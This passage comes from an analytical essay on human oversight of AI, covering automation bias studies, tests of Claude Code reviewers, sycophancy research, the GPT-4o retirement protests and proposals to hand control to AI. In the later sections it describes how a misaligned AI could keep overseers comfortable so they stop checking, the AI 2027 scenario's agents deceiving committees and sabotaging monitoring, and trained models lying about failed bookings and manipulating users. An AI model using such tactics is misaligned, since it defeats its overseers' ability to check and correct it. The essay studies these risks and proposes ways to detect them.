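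Concern that outlasts enjoyment would be more useful to a public than to the port owner, who can always order her staff to bring the serial back. Voters who dislike their own habit can support a law that limits AI entertainment for everyone, and no single voter can repeal it when tempted. But they would have to support the law while still enjoying what it restricts.

### Whether an attentive minority is enough

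Most people may never need to follow AI policy, as long as they respond when the few who do follow it raise the alarm. Prior's figures give this view some support. In them, 30 per cent of people ranked news among their three favourite kinds of programme, and 53 per cent were indifferent to it or disliked it. Of every 100 votes from these two groups, the news fans would cast about 35 without cable or the internet and about 42 with both. Entertainment increased the news fans' share of the vote by keeping some of the others at home.

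Prior (2007), in *So much news, so few fans*, is less comfortable with this result. He writes that entertainment fans never consciously weigh their pleasure against the drawbacks of leaving politics to "news junkies and politicians". A small shareholder can rely on a large one because both want the share price to rise, but attentive citizens may want something quite different from everybody else. Some of the most attentive people in AI policy, for example, are investors with fortunes at stake.

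A warning must also reach people who are doing something else. Chen and Yang found that when a student learned about a censored event from foreign news, their roommate became only about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's model, news that spreads this weakly reaches most students only if many more of them start reading it themselves. A warning about AI policy would be legal to repeat in a democracy, which should help it spread, but it would compete with much better entertainment.

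The usual ways of warning the public have also lost much of their audience. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who get information about the government from local television news every day fell from 52 per cent in 2019 to 34 per cent in 2026. Daily use of chatbots for the same purpose rose from 6 to 11 per cent between 2024 and 2026, though only 7 per cent of people put much trust in what chatbots tell them about the government. If daily use keeps growing, more people will learn about AI policy from the systems that the policy is meant to control.

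The attentive minority also depends on the majority to help pay for the news it reads. Newspaper circulation appears, from Gentzkow's figures, to have fallen faster in the states that got television first. Many of the readers who left had probably cared little about politics, but someone who bought a newspaper for the sport still helped to pay the reporter who covered planning meetings. If readers like that get their sports coverage from an AI companion instead, the newspaper may let that reporter go, and the few citizens who read her stories closely will know less about what the planners have approved.

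## People who review AI output today

People whose job is to review an AI system's output see each decision on screen, are paid to read it, and can reject it with a click, whereas a voter who wants to check AI policy has to go looking for it. If reviewers still approve decisions without reading them, then rubber-stamping can happen without a superstimulus.

People who review AI output today often stop overseeing it closely. Claude Code, an AI agent made by the company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its users' computers. In its manual mode, it asks permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. To test how closely people were reading, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through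 a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than most programmers because they weren't working on their own projects. Those low stakes don't explain why they caught less as a session went on, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make an automated check the default.

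### Why effort falls as accuracy rises

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a bad recommendation when the evidence against it is on her screen, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Checking less can also be a sensible response to a good system, although the word "bias" suggests an error of reasoning.

Fabrizio Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, shows this with a model of a recruiter who must accept or reject a job candidate. An AI system gives each candidate a score *x* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the share of candidates who are good and *a* is the precision of the AI, the chance that a candidate with score *x* is good is

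$$P = \frac{x^{a-1}\,p}{x^{a-1}\,p + (1-x)^{a-1}(1-p)}$$

When *a* is 1, the score is useless and *P* equals *p*. As *a* grows, *P* moves closer to 0 or 1 for most candidates. The recruiter can go by the score, or she can study the candidate at a cost *C* and be certain of deciding correctly. If a right decision is worth 1 to her, she studies the candidate only when *P* is between *C* and 1 − *C*. Outside that range, her risk of being wrong is smaller than the cost of checking.

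Suppose half the candidates are good. The table shows what the recruiter does with three AI systems (*a* = 2, 3 and 7), first when the effort of checking equals a tenth of the value of a right decision and then when it equals a fifth.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Checked, *C* = 0.1 | Wrong decisions, *C* = 0.1 | Checked, *C* = 0.2 | Wrong decisions, *C* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 60% | 4.0% |
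| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 99.2% | 2% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.3% |

At the lower cost, improving the AI from 75 to 87.5 per cent accuracy halves the checking and leads to more wrong decisions. Improving it to 99.2 per cent almost ends the checking, but errors fall because the AI makes so few. The recruiter always acts in her own interest, but her employer suffers if a bad hire harms the company more than it harms her.

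Dell’Acqua also shows that, in his model, a recruiter who underrates the AI makes better decisions because she keeps checking. That result depends on his simplifying assumption that anyone who checks gets the answer right.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick out people with strong mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tests adults' skills. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one that was almost always right, or no AI. He told those with an AI how accurate it was.

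The first 12 applications were for practice. The results below cover the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. These results are approximate because they adjust for differences between the recruiters.

| AI the recruiter had | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75% |
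| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 per cent AI. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder than usual. The groups hardly differed in how often they clicked to see more information.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. The gap between 74 and 75 per cent could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point measure that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did about 0.2 points better, which is on the border of statistical significance. Popular accounts have made the result sound stronger. In the experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, but an account by Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration*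 (Collins, 2024), states that they made worse ones.

Recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate would have got about 85 per cent of their decisions right by accepting everything it recommended. They got 74 per cent right, so they must have rejected more good recommendations than bad ones. They rejected about a quarter of its recommendations without spending any more time on the applications than people who had no AI, so trusting the AI too much was not their only problem. An owner who turned down ten of her forty proposals at random would look more independent than the port owner, but her company might be worse off.

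### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. At the Wharton School, they ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a patch of weed doubles every day and covers a harbour on day 30, on what day does it cover half? Many people say day 15, but the answer is day 29.

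In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and others with the tempting wrong answer and a confident explanation. People consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

People working alone got 46 per cent of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71 per cent right when its answer was correct and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone. Those who had received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not clearly less confident.

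The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how much people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and some participants may have thought the question through and agreed. The fall from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the chatbot on only about half the questions, so the effect on those questions must have been about twice as large.

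Using the chatbot was also a reasonable choice. If half its answers were right, people with access to it would have averaged about 51 per cent, still better than working alone. They could not have known that the researchers had tampered with it, and ChatGPT had probably been right far more often when they used it at home.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, they got 33 per cent right, while people with unlimited time got 47 per cent. Under the same 30-second limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71 per cent right when it was correct and 12 per cent when it was wrong. People in a hurry are therefore the most tempted to use AI, and they are also badly placed to notice its mistakes. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were misled more easily, and people who enjoy hard thinking were misled less easily.

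### Neglect or better-aimed attention

People rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience with coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

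Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On that reading, experienced users are delegating, and they might even oversee the agent more meaningfully than beginners, who approve dozens of commands they don't understand.

But interruptions could rise without anyone paying closer attention. Someone who approves each step seldom needs to interrupt, because she can stop the agent by refusing the next step. Once she turns approvals off, interrupting is the main way to stop it. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had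 what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it sometimes presents before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to run a command. This is better evidence that people choose what to review closely. Plans are written in ordinary language and are easy to change at that stage. But people may also reject plans because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one. Claude Code can also run a dangerous command while carrying out a plan that looked harmless and was.

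Settling the question would require planting errors in the AI output that new and experienced users review, then comparing how many each group caught. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands did not make that comparison. The port owner may be right to read a few plans carefully and skip the routine requests, but she would need a test like this to know whether she was catching errors.

### The chance of catching a bad decision

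A simple formula shows how much a reviewer can skip. Suppose a system makes *n* bad decisions. The reviewer examines a share *s* of all decisions, chosen at random, and when she examines a bad one she spots the flaw with probability *q*. Her chance of catching any particular bad decision is *sq*, so her chance of missing all of them is (1 − *sq*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Her chance of catching at least one is

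$$1 - (1 - sq)^n$$

With 20 bad decisions and *q* at 0.3, a reviewer who examines half of all decisions has about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one bad one. If she examines 2 per cent, the chance is about 11 per cent. For a 50 per cent chance, she needs to examine about 11 per cent of decisions, which for the port owner means four or five of her forty proposals a day.

Even the reviewer who examines half the decisions stops only three of the 20 bad ones on average, so she has to look for others once she finds one. If a single bad decision could ruin the company, *n* is 1, and her chance of catching it is only 15 per cent.

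The formula assumes that reviews are independent, so that missing one flaw doesn't make her more likely to miss the next. If every tester in Anthropic's experiment had a 13.6 per cent chance of catching each dangerous command, someone who faced 20 of them would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time. But if 13.6 per cent of testers read everything and the rest read nothing, most would catch none, however many they faced. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment fits both explanations. Independence also fails when all the bad decisions share a flaw that the reviewer doesn't understand, or when a misaligned system saves them for times when she is distracted.

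### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 14*. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and migration. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

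The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

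Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do. The port owner could understand her system, know about automation bias and have a stop button beside her chair, and still approve forty proposals in two minutes. A regulator might argue that an interface that makes this easy doesn't allow effective oversight. But the article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, and knowing about a bias may not be enough to overcome it.

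### Ways to keep reviewers checking

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without payment or feedback, but still followed wrong advice more than half the time. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which helped.

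Feedback is hard to give in real work because nobody may know for months whether a decision was right. In airport security, software adds pictures of guns or knives to X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether she caught them. The port company could similarly have outsiders write ten bad proposals a month and mix them in with the 1,200 real ones. The share of the planted proposals that the owner rejected would estimate *sq* in the formula. The estimate would hold only for the kinds of error the outsiders thought of, and only if the owner couldn't recognise their proposals by their style.

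Another approach is to require the reviewer to record her own decision before she sees the AI's. She then can't simply adopt its answer, and she can look more closely where the two disagree. But this takes as long as doing the job without AI, and a reviewer in a hurry can write down a guess. It is practical for two or three proposals a day, chosen at random, and helps only if her own judgment is good enough to be worth comparing with the AI's.

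Dell'Acqua suggests that organisations may sometimes get better results from a less accurate AI because it keeps people alert. But in his experiment, recruiters with the almost perfect AI did best by a wide margin, and they would have done even better if they had never overruled it.

Anthropic chose to rely less on human reviewers. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have by default used an automated check that blocks risky commands. The check stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so the check and the testers together would have stopped just under 90 per cent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Using a second AI is a sensible way to deal with reviewers' fatigue, but somebody then has to make sure that it keeps working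 and doesn't share the first one's faults.

### What would happen without the serial

Many of these reviewers checked very little, even though none of them had anything like the port owner's serial. In Dell'Acqua's model, the serial would increase the burden of checking. If it doubled that burden from 0.1 to 0.2, and the AI were 87.5 per cent accurate, the share of decisions she checks would fall from 41 to 26 per cent and her wrong decisions would more than double. Comfort does real damage in this example, but taking the serial away would undo it.

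With an AI that is 99.2 per cent accurate, taking the serial away would raise the share of proposals she checks only from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. If she also valued each right decision ten times as much, she would still check only about 7 per cent. Powerful AI systems are likely to be at least this accurate on routine decisions, so even an owner with no entertainment would have little reason to read most of the AI's proposals.

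Comfort might matter more after something has gone wrong. A bored reviewer who learns that she approved a disastrous proposal will probably read the next few carefully, just as feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants more careful. The port owner might do the same for a week. But she would miss an episode of her serial each evening she spent reading, and if all the week's proposals turned out to be sound, she would soon have a good excuse to go back to it.

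## A misaligned AI that keeps its overseers comfortable

So far the port owner's system has entertained her only because it was built to please her. Suppose instead that it is misaligned and aims to keep adding to its own computing power, and that her refusals are the main obstacle. It could lie to her about what its proposals would do. Or it could describe them accurately and put its effort into the serial and the friendly talk at breakfast, until reading proposals seems pointless to her and life without the system seems bleak. Sejanus and Wei Zhongxian used their rulers' comforts in much the same way, if the hostile accounts of them are right.

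### Why comfort might work better than lies

If the system reports that a crane passed its inspection and the crane then collapses, the owner has evidence that the report was false, and her staff will start checking everything else the system has told her. Distracting her with a serial leaves no such evidence. She approves a proposal to buy ten thousand extra processors because she hasn't read it, and anyone who objects later will find that the proposal was accurate and that she approved it.

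The comfort such an AI provides also looks like good service, because an overseer who bought the system to save time would expect a well-made one to be pleasant to use. An engineer who warned her that it had become suspiciously enjoyable would have trouble explaining what was wrong.

Comfort could weaken her oversight by stopping her from reading the proposals, which has been the danger in the serial from the start. It could also make her unwilling to act on what she reads. An owner might study every proposal, find one that alarms her, and still keep the system running because it has become her closest friend.

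The system would probably still have to lie occasionally. If she asked whether it was making the serial to keep her away from the proposals, it would have to lie, confess or change the subject, so the tactic works best on people who are too contented to ask. She can't rely on the answer, but she loses nothing by asking, and a false answer would give investigators a lie they could expose.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

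*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed scenario offered as a best guess about the coming years, has some of these elements. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, and the company's safety team finds signs of this. A committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, one of two, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals instead of the company's.

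Agent-5 has an excellent sense of which evidence would make the committee stop the project and which would make it more trusting, and it makes sure the committee sees only the second kind. By December 2027, almost all senior officials with access to Agent-5 spend hours every day on video calls with its charismatic avatar. It gives them better advice than their staff and is better company than any human. Losing it would feel to them like having to work without a laptop and being "abandoned by your best friend".

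By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always give it. Even suspicious people often become less wary after long conversations with it. By late 2029 many leaders and managers only pretend to do their jobs, while other people live on a luxurious guaranteed income. Those who are still frightened or unhappy have nobody in particular to complain to, and most choose "hyper-entertainment" instead. In 2030 a successor to Agent-5 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

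The closing scene is set in the 2030s, after Agent-4 has got rid of everyone who could have refused to approve its actions. Bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, sit in something like offices, reading reports of what is going on and excitedly approving of all of it. Their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives, presumably because its training left it wanting approval.

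Comfort contributes little to humans losing control in this scenario. The committee votes to keep Agent-4 before anyone has befriended Agent-5. Agent-4 hides its real research behind needlessly confusing explanations, and Agent-5 sabotages the monitoring it was supposed to be under. Agent-5 also trades favours among politicians, and officials are always afraid of falling behind China. According to the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control. The hyper-entertainment arrives about two years later, so it can't have caused the loss of power.

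The officials' friendship with Agent-5 is a better example of comfort weakening oversight, because it forms while they could still switch the system off. But they also have other reasons to leave it on, since it is very useful to them and the evidence they have seen indicates that it is safe. An official who disliked its company might well have left it on too.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also avoid giving Agent-5 irresistible powers of persuasion. They aren't sure that even a superintelligent AI could talk a typical person into anything, so they make it very good at ordinary lobbying and office politics. They think the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the story easier to believe, but it also means the story doesn't test whether comfort could make overseers less vigilant even when they were seeing accurate evidence.

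### Training a model to be liked

An AI system could learn to keep people comfortable without planning to. Developers often train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model's responses are scored and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores come from users, training favours whatever users like, including things that are bad for them. One result is *sycophancy*, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them too readily.

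In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3, a small open model, on the approval of simulated users played by other AI models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Over several rounds, they rewarded conversations the users liked and discouraged those they disliked. The model learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to go back to drugs or commit a theft. When its tool for booking tickets failed, it learned to say that the booking had gone through.

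Williams and colleagues then used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Such a reply is much harder to object to because it contains no false statement and sounds considerate. The result suggests that an AI trained to please people might turn to something like comfort when its developers get good at catching lies.

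The harm could also be limited to a few users. In one version, only 2 per cent of the simulated users seeking therapy would reward bad advice, and the model, trained only to earn approval, learned to give it to them while treating the other 98 per cent properly. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect how it chose its answers, so it is hard to say whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

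The experiment involved no real people, and Williams and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which bad behaviour could earn approval. It is good evidence that such training can produce manipulative models, but not of how often it does so in commercial products. The models were also small by 2026 standards.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

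Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The update reached everyone on 25 April. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

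OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Using the port owner's approval to measure how well her system serves her has the same weakness, because she can truthfully say every evening that she is delighted with it whether or not the ports are running well.

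The episode also gives some reason for optimism. The experts noticed that something was wrong even though the average user had enjoyed the model, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. But it could do so because the people deciding were not being flattered, or at least did not depend on the flattery, whereas the woman who decides at the port company is also the one being flattered.

### What flattery does to judgment

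A pleasant AI would be harmless if people enjoyed its flattery but ignored it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to test whether people do this. They added a third when they published the work in *Science* the following year.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other members had decided that each of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. Across all the kinds of request in the study, they report that models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

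In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. The researchers had told the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were than people who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. They trusted the approving version more and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

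The other two experiments used written cases from the forum, so participants judged someone else's quarrel. In one of them, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its flattery changed their judgment just as much. The port owner knows that a machine is complimenting her, but this experiment suggests that knowing it may not protect her.

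The study compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from people who felt worse about themselves after an AI criticised them. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who was in the right, so the flattered participants may sometimes have been the better judges. The written cases are stronger evidence of harm, because other people had already judged the behaviour to be wrong and flattery moved participants away from that judgement.

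A quarrel with a friend is also very different from a decision about a port. But the owner may eventually wonder whether she is neglecting her company, and the obvious way to find out is to ask the system. Like the questions in the experiments, this one is about the asker's own conduct. A system trained to be liked might tell her that she has earned a rest and that good leaders trust the people and tools they have chosen. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants described the flattering AI as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. She might likewise mistake the system's reply for an independent assessment of how well she oversees it.

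### Users who fought to keep GPT-4o

The version of GPT-4o without the withdrawn update later became the best real example of people resisting a decision to switch a model off. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed that decision within 24 hours after an overwhelming number of requests from paying customers.

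Some of the protesters were grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes an English-speaking user who said the removal felt "like losing a companion", and a Japanese user who had cried all morning. In the scenario *AI 2027*, senior officials feel this way about a superintelligent adviser at the end of 2027. Ordinary customers felt this way about GPT-4o, which was far from superintelligent, four months after the scenario was published.

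*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of an emotional relationship with GPT-4o in 402 (27 per cent). Users also made more practical objections, saying that they had spent a long time learning to work with the model, that they had lost it without notice, and that paying customers should be able to choose their own tools. Those are reasonable objections to losing any good product. People who post in a protest are unlikely to be typical users, so the 27 per cent figure doesn't measure how common attachment was among everyone who used the model.

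On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and that newer models had some of the warmth people missed. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time the company went ahead and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Software developers could still use it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

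The 0.1 per cent share understates the remaining attachment to GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so most users could not have chosen it. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1 per cent of them is half a million people.

Users' resistance delayed the retirement by about six months, and OpenAI used their complaints to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If a company withdrew a model because people had become too attached to it, demand from those people could lead the company to build the same attractive qualities into the replacement.

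*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern. Nothing in the GPT-4o case suggests that the model was trying to save itself. Its defenders were customers, who could complain or cancel their subscriptions but had no vote on its retirement. If officials or owners were as fond of a system, its defenders would include people who decide whether to switch it off. In a committee that split 6–4, like the one in *AI 2027*, one or two attached members could decide the outcome.

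### Telling helpful comfort from disarming comfort

The port owner can't tell whether her system is aligned by how comfortable it makes her. Let *A* mean that it is aligned, *M* that it is misaligned, and *C* that she has had a comfortable year. Probability theory gives the odds she should assign after that year:

$$\frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(A \mid C)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(C \mid A)}$$

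The last fraction compares how likely a comfortable year is under each kind of system. If both would provide one, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. An owner who began the year thinking there was a one in ten chance of misalignment should still think so at the end. A period of good behavior should reassure the owner only to the extent that a misaligned system would have been likely to misbehave during it. In *AI 2027*, people make the mistake of growing more confident with every week that passes without treachery, although the AI is waiting until it is sure of winning.

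The owner can learn more by measuring how comfort affects her than by guessing at the system's motives. Her staff could switch the serial off in randomly chosen weeks, while outsiders slip a few bad proposals in among the real ones throughout the year. If she rejects six in ten of the planted proposals without the serial and one in ten with it, the serial is weakening her oversight, whatever the system's goals are. The comparison is imperfect because missing the serial may distract her in the weeks without it. It also works only if her staff keep the serial off when she asks for it back.

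She could also watch how the system responds when she tries to depend on it less. An aligned system should help her hire an independent auditor, train a deputy to run the ports without it, or buy her entertainment from an unconnected company. A misaligned system might also help, in order to look aligned. But she would then have her auditor and deputy, so asking is worthwhile even if the response doesn't show whether the system is aligned.

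Buying the serial elsewhere would also prevent the system that writes the proposals from deciding when she is most absorbed, though it would not make the serial less absorbing.

### Whether such a system would need the tactic

A very capable misaligned AI might not need to keep its overseers comfortable. If it could forge convincing evidence, as Agent-5 does, it would not need to distract the people who examine that evidence. It might not need to deceive them often either, since an owner has little reason to check a system that is nearly always right. A good track record also reassures deputies, auditors and regulators at once, whereas a serial has to suit each person's taste. The owner's staff may also notice if she stops coming to meetings because she is absorbed in one.

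Comfort would be most useful to a less capable system whose overseers were good at detecting lies. It could also matter after a serious accident, when the owner would start reading again and would have to consider switching the system off. A good record would count for less then, but her affection for the system might survive, and she might accept an apology from it that she would never accept from a supplier.

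The evidence from real products fits a simpler explanation: companies make AI pleasant because pleasant products sell. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to reduce flattery when it brings people back. Neither the withdrawn update nor the affection for GPT-4o required a model that planned to weaken oversight.

The port owner might stop reading the proposals for the same reasons in either case, but the consequences would differ. If her system were merely too pleasant, the proposals she approved unread would contain ordinary mistakes, some in her favour and some not. The system's maker might correct it once customers or regulators complained, as OpenAI did. If the system were misaligned, the mistakes would tend to favour its own goals, and it would have a reason to make itself harder to replace.

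A misaligned system could also benefit from comfort it did not arrange. Suppose its developer had spent years making the product as enjoyable as possible, for purely commercial reasons, and a later version turned out to have goals of its own. The owner would already have stopped reading its reports and would already dread losing it. Investigators who searched the system for a plan to distract her would find none, because the product team had made it so enjoyable before the misaligned version existed.

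## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

In 2026 several writers argued that people should one day deliberately give control to AI systems that are aligned and run things better than people do. Suppose the port owner's system is like this. She would have approved most of the proposals she now approves unread, and she would often have been wrong to refuse the others. The fifth step of the argument holds that unreviewed decisions differ from those an attentive principal would have made, but with this system the differences might mostly be improvements.

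### The case for a handover

The essayist Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. According to *AI: ‘Handoverism’* (Parekh, 2026), Alexander distinguishes handover from *successionism*, the belief that AI should succeed humans as rulers of Earth, even at humans' expense. Supporters of a handover put human interests first but think aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. They see government as a service that people should take from whoever provides it best.

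Alexander describes five versions of a handover. In the last, called "God", people ask a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander adds the condition that people first determine to their own satisfaction that the AI is fully aligned.

An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing decisions to AIs that reflect on moral philosophy, because they are more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to make horrendous mistakes. It answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the default course disenfranchises far more beings, and more seriously. That may be a reason to accept the loss of self-government, but it doesn't reduce what people would lose.

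### What *AI 2040* proposes

The most detailed plan for a handover is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It describes a scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence. AI companies publish their research, and each country can check what the other is doing. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, whereas the group writes that it would have come in 2030 without government action.

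Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the transfer in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the two countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as able as the best human experts, and set billions of them to work on alignment and other problems. Nobody assumes that these AIs are aligned. They stay in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

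Once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they hand the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Humans keep the "policy layer", so a president still makes day-to-day decisions. But an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles, and it refuses if someone attempts a coup or tries to launch them for no reason. Alexander reasons that once the AIs are safe, the remaining dangers, such as nuclear war or a broken treaty, come from people.

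The date can slip. The pause may continue indefinitely if alignment stays unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and he sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

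Plan A would also make it unusually hard for people to stay attentive. Its citizens' dividend, adjusted for falling prices, rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. People would therefore face the decision that most needs careful judgment after several years of extraordinary comfort. According to Alexander, the hope behind Plan A is that AI forecasters will help voters and politicians judge well, but people would then be relying on AI advice about how far to trust AIs. Having AIs from rival countries monitor each other reduces this problem, unless they all share the same flaw.

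### Well kept but not self-governing

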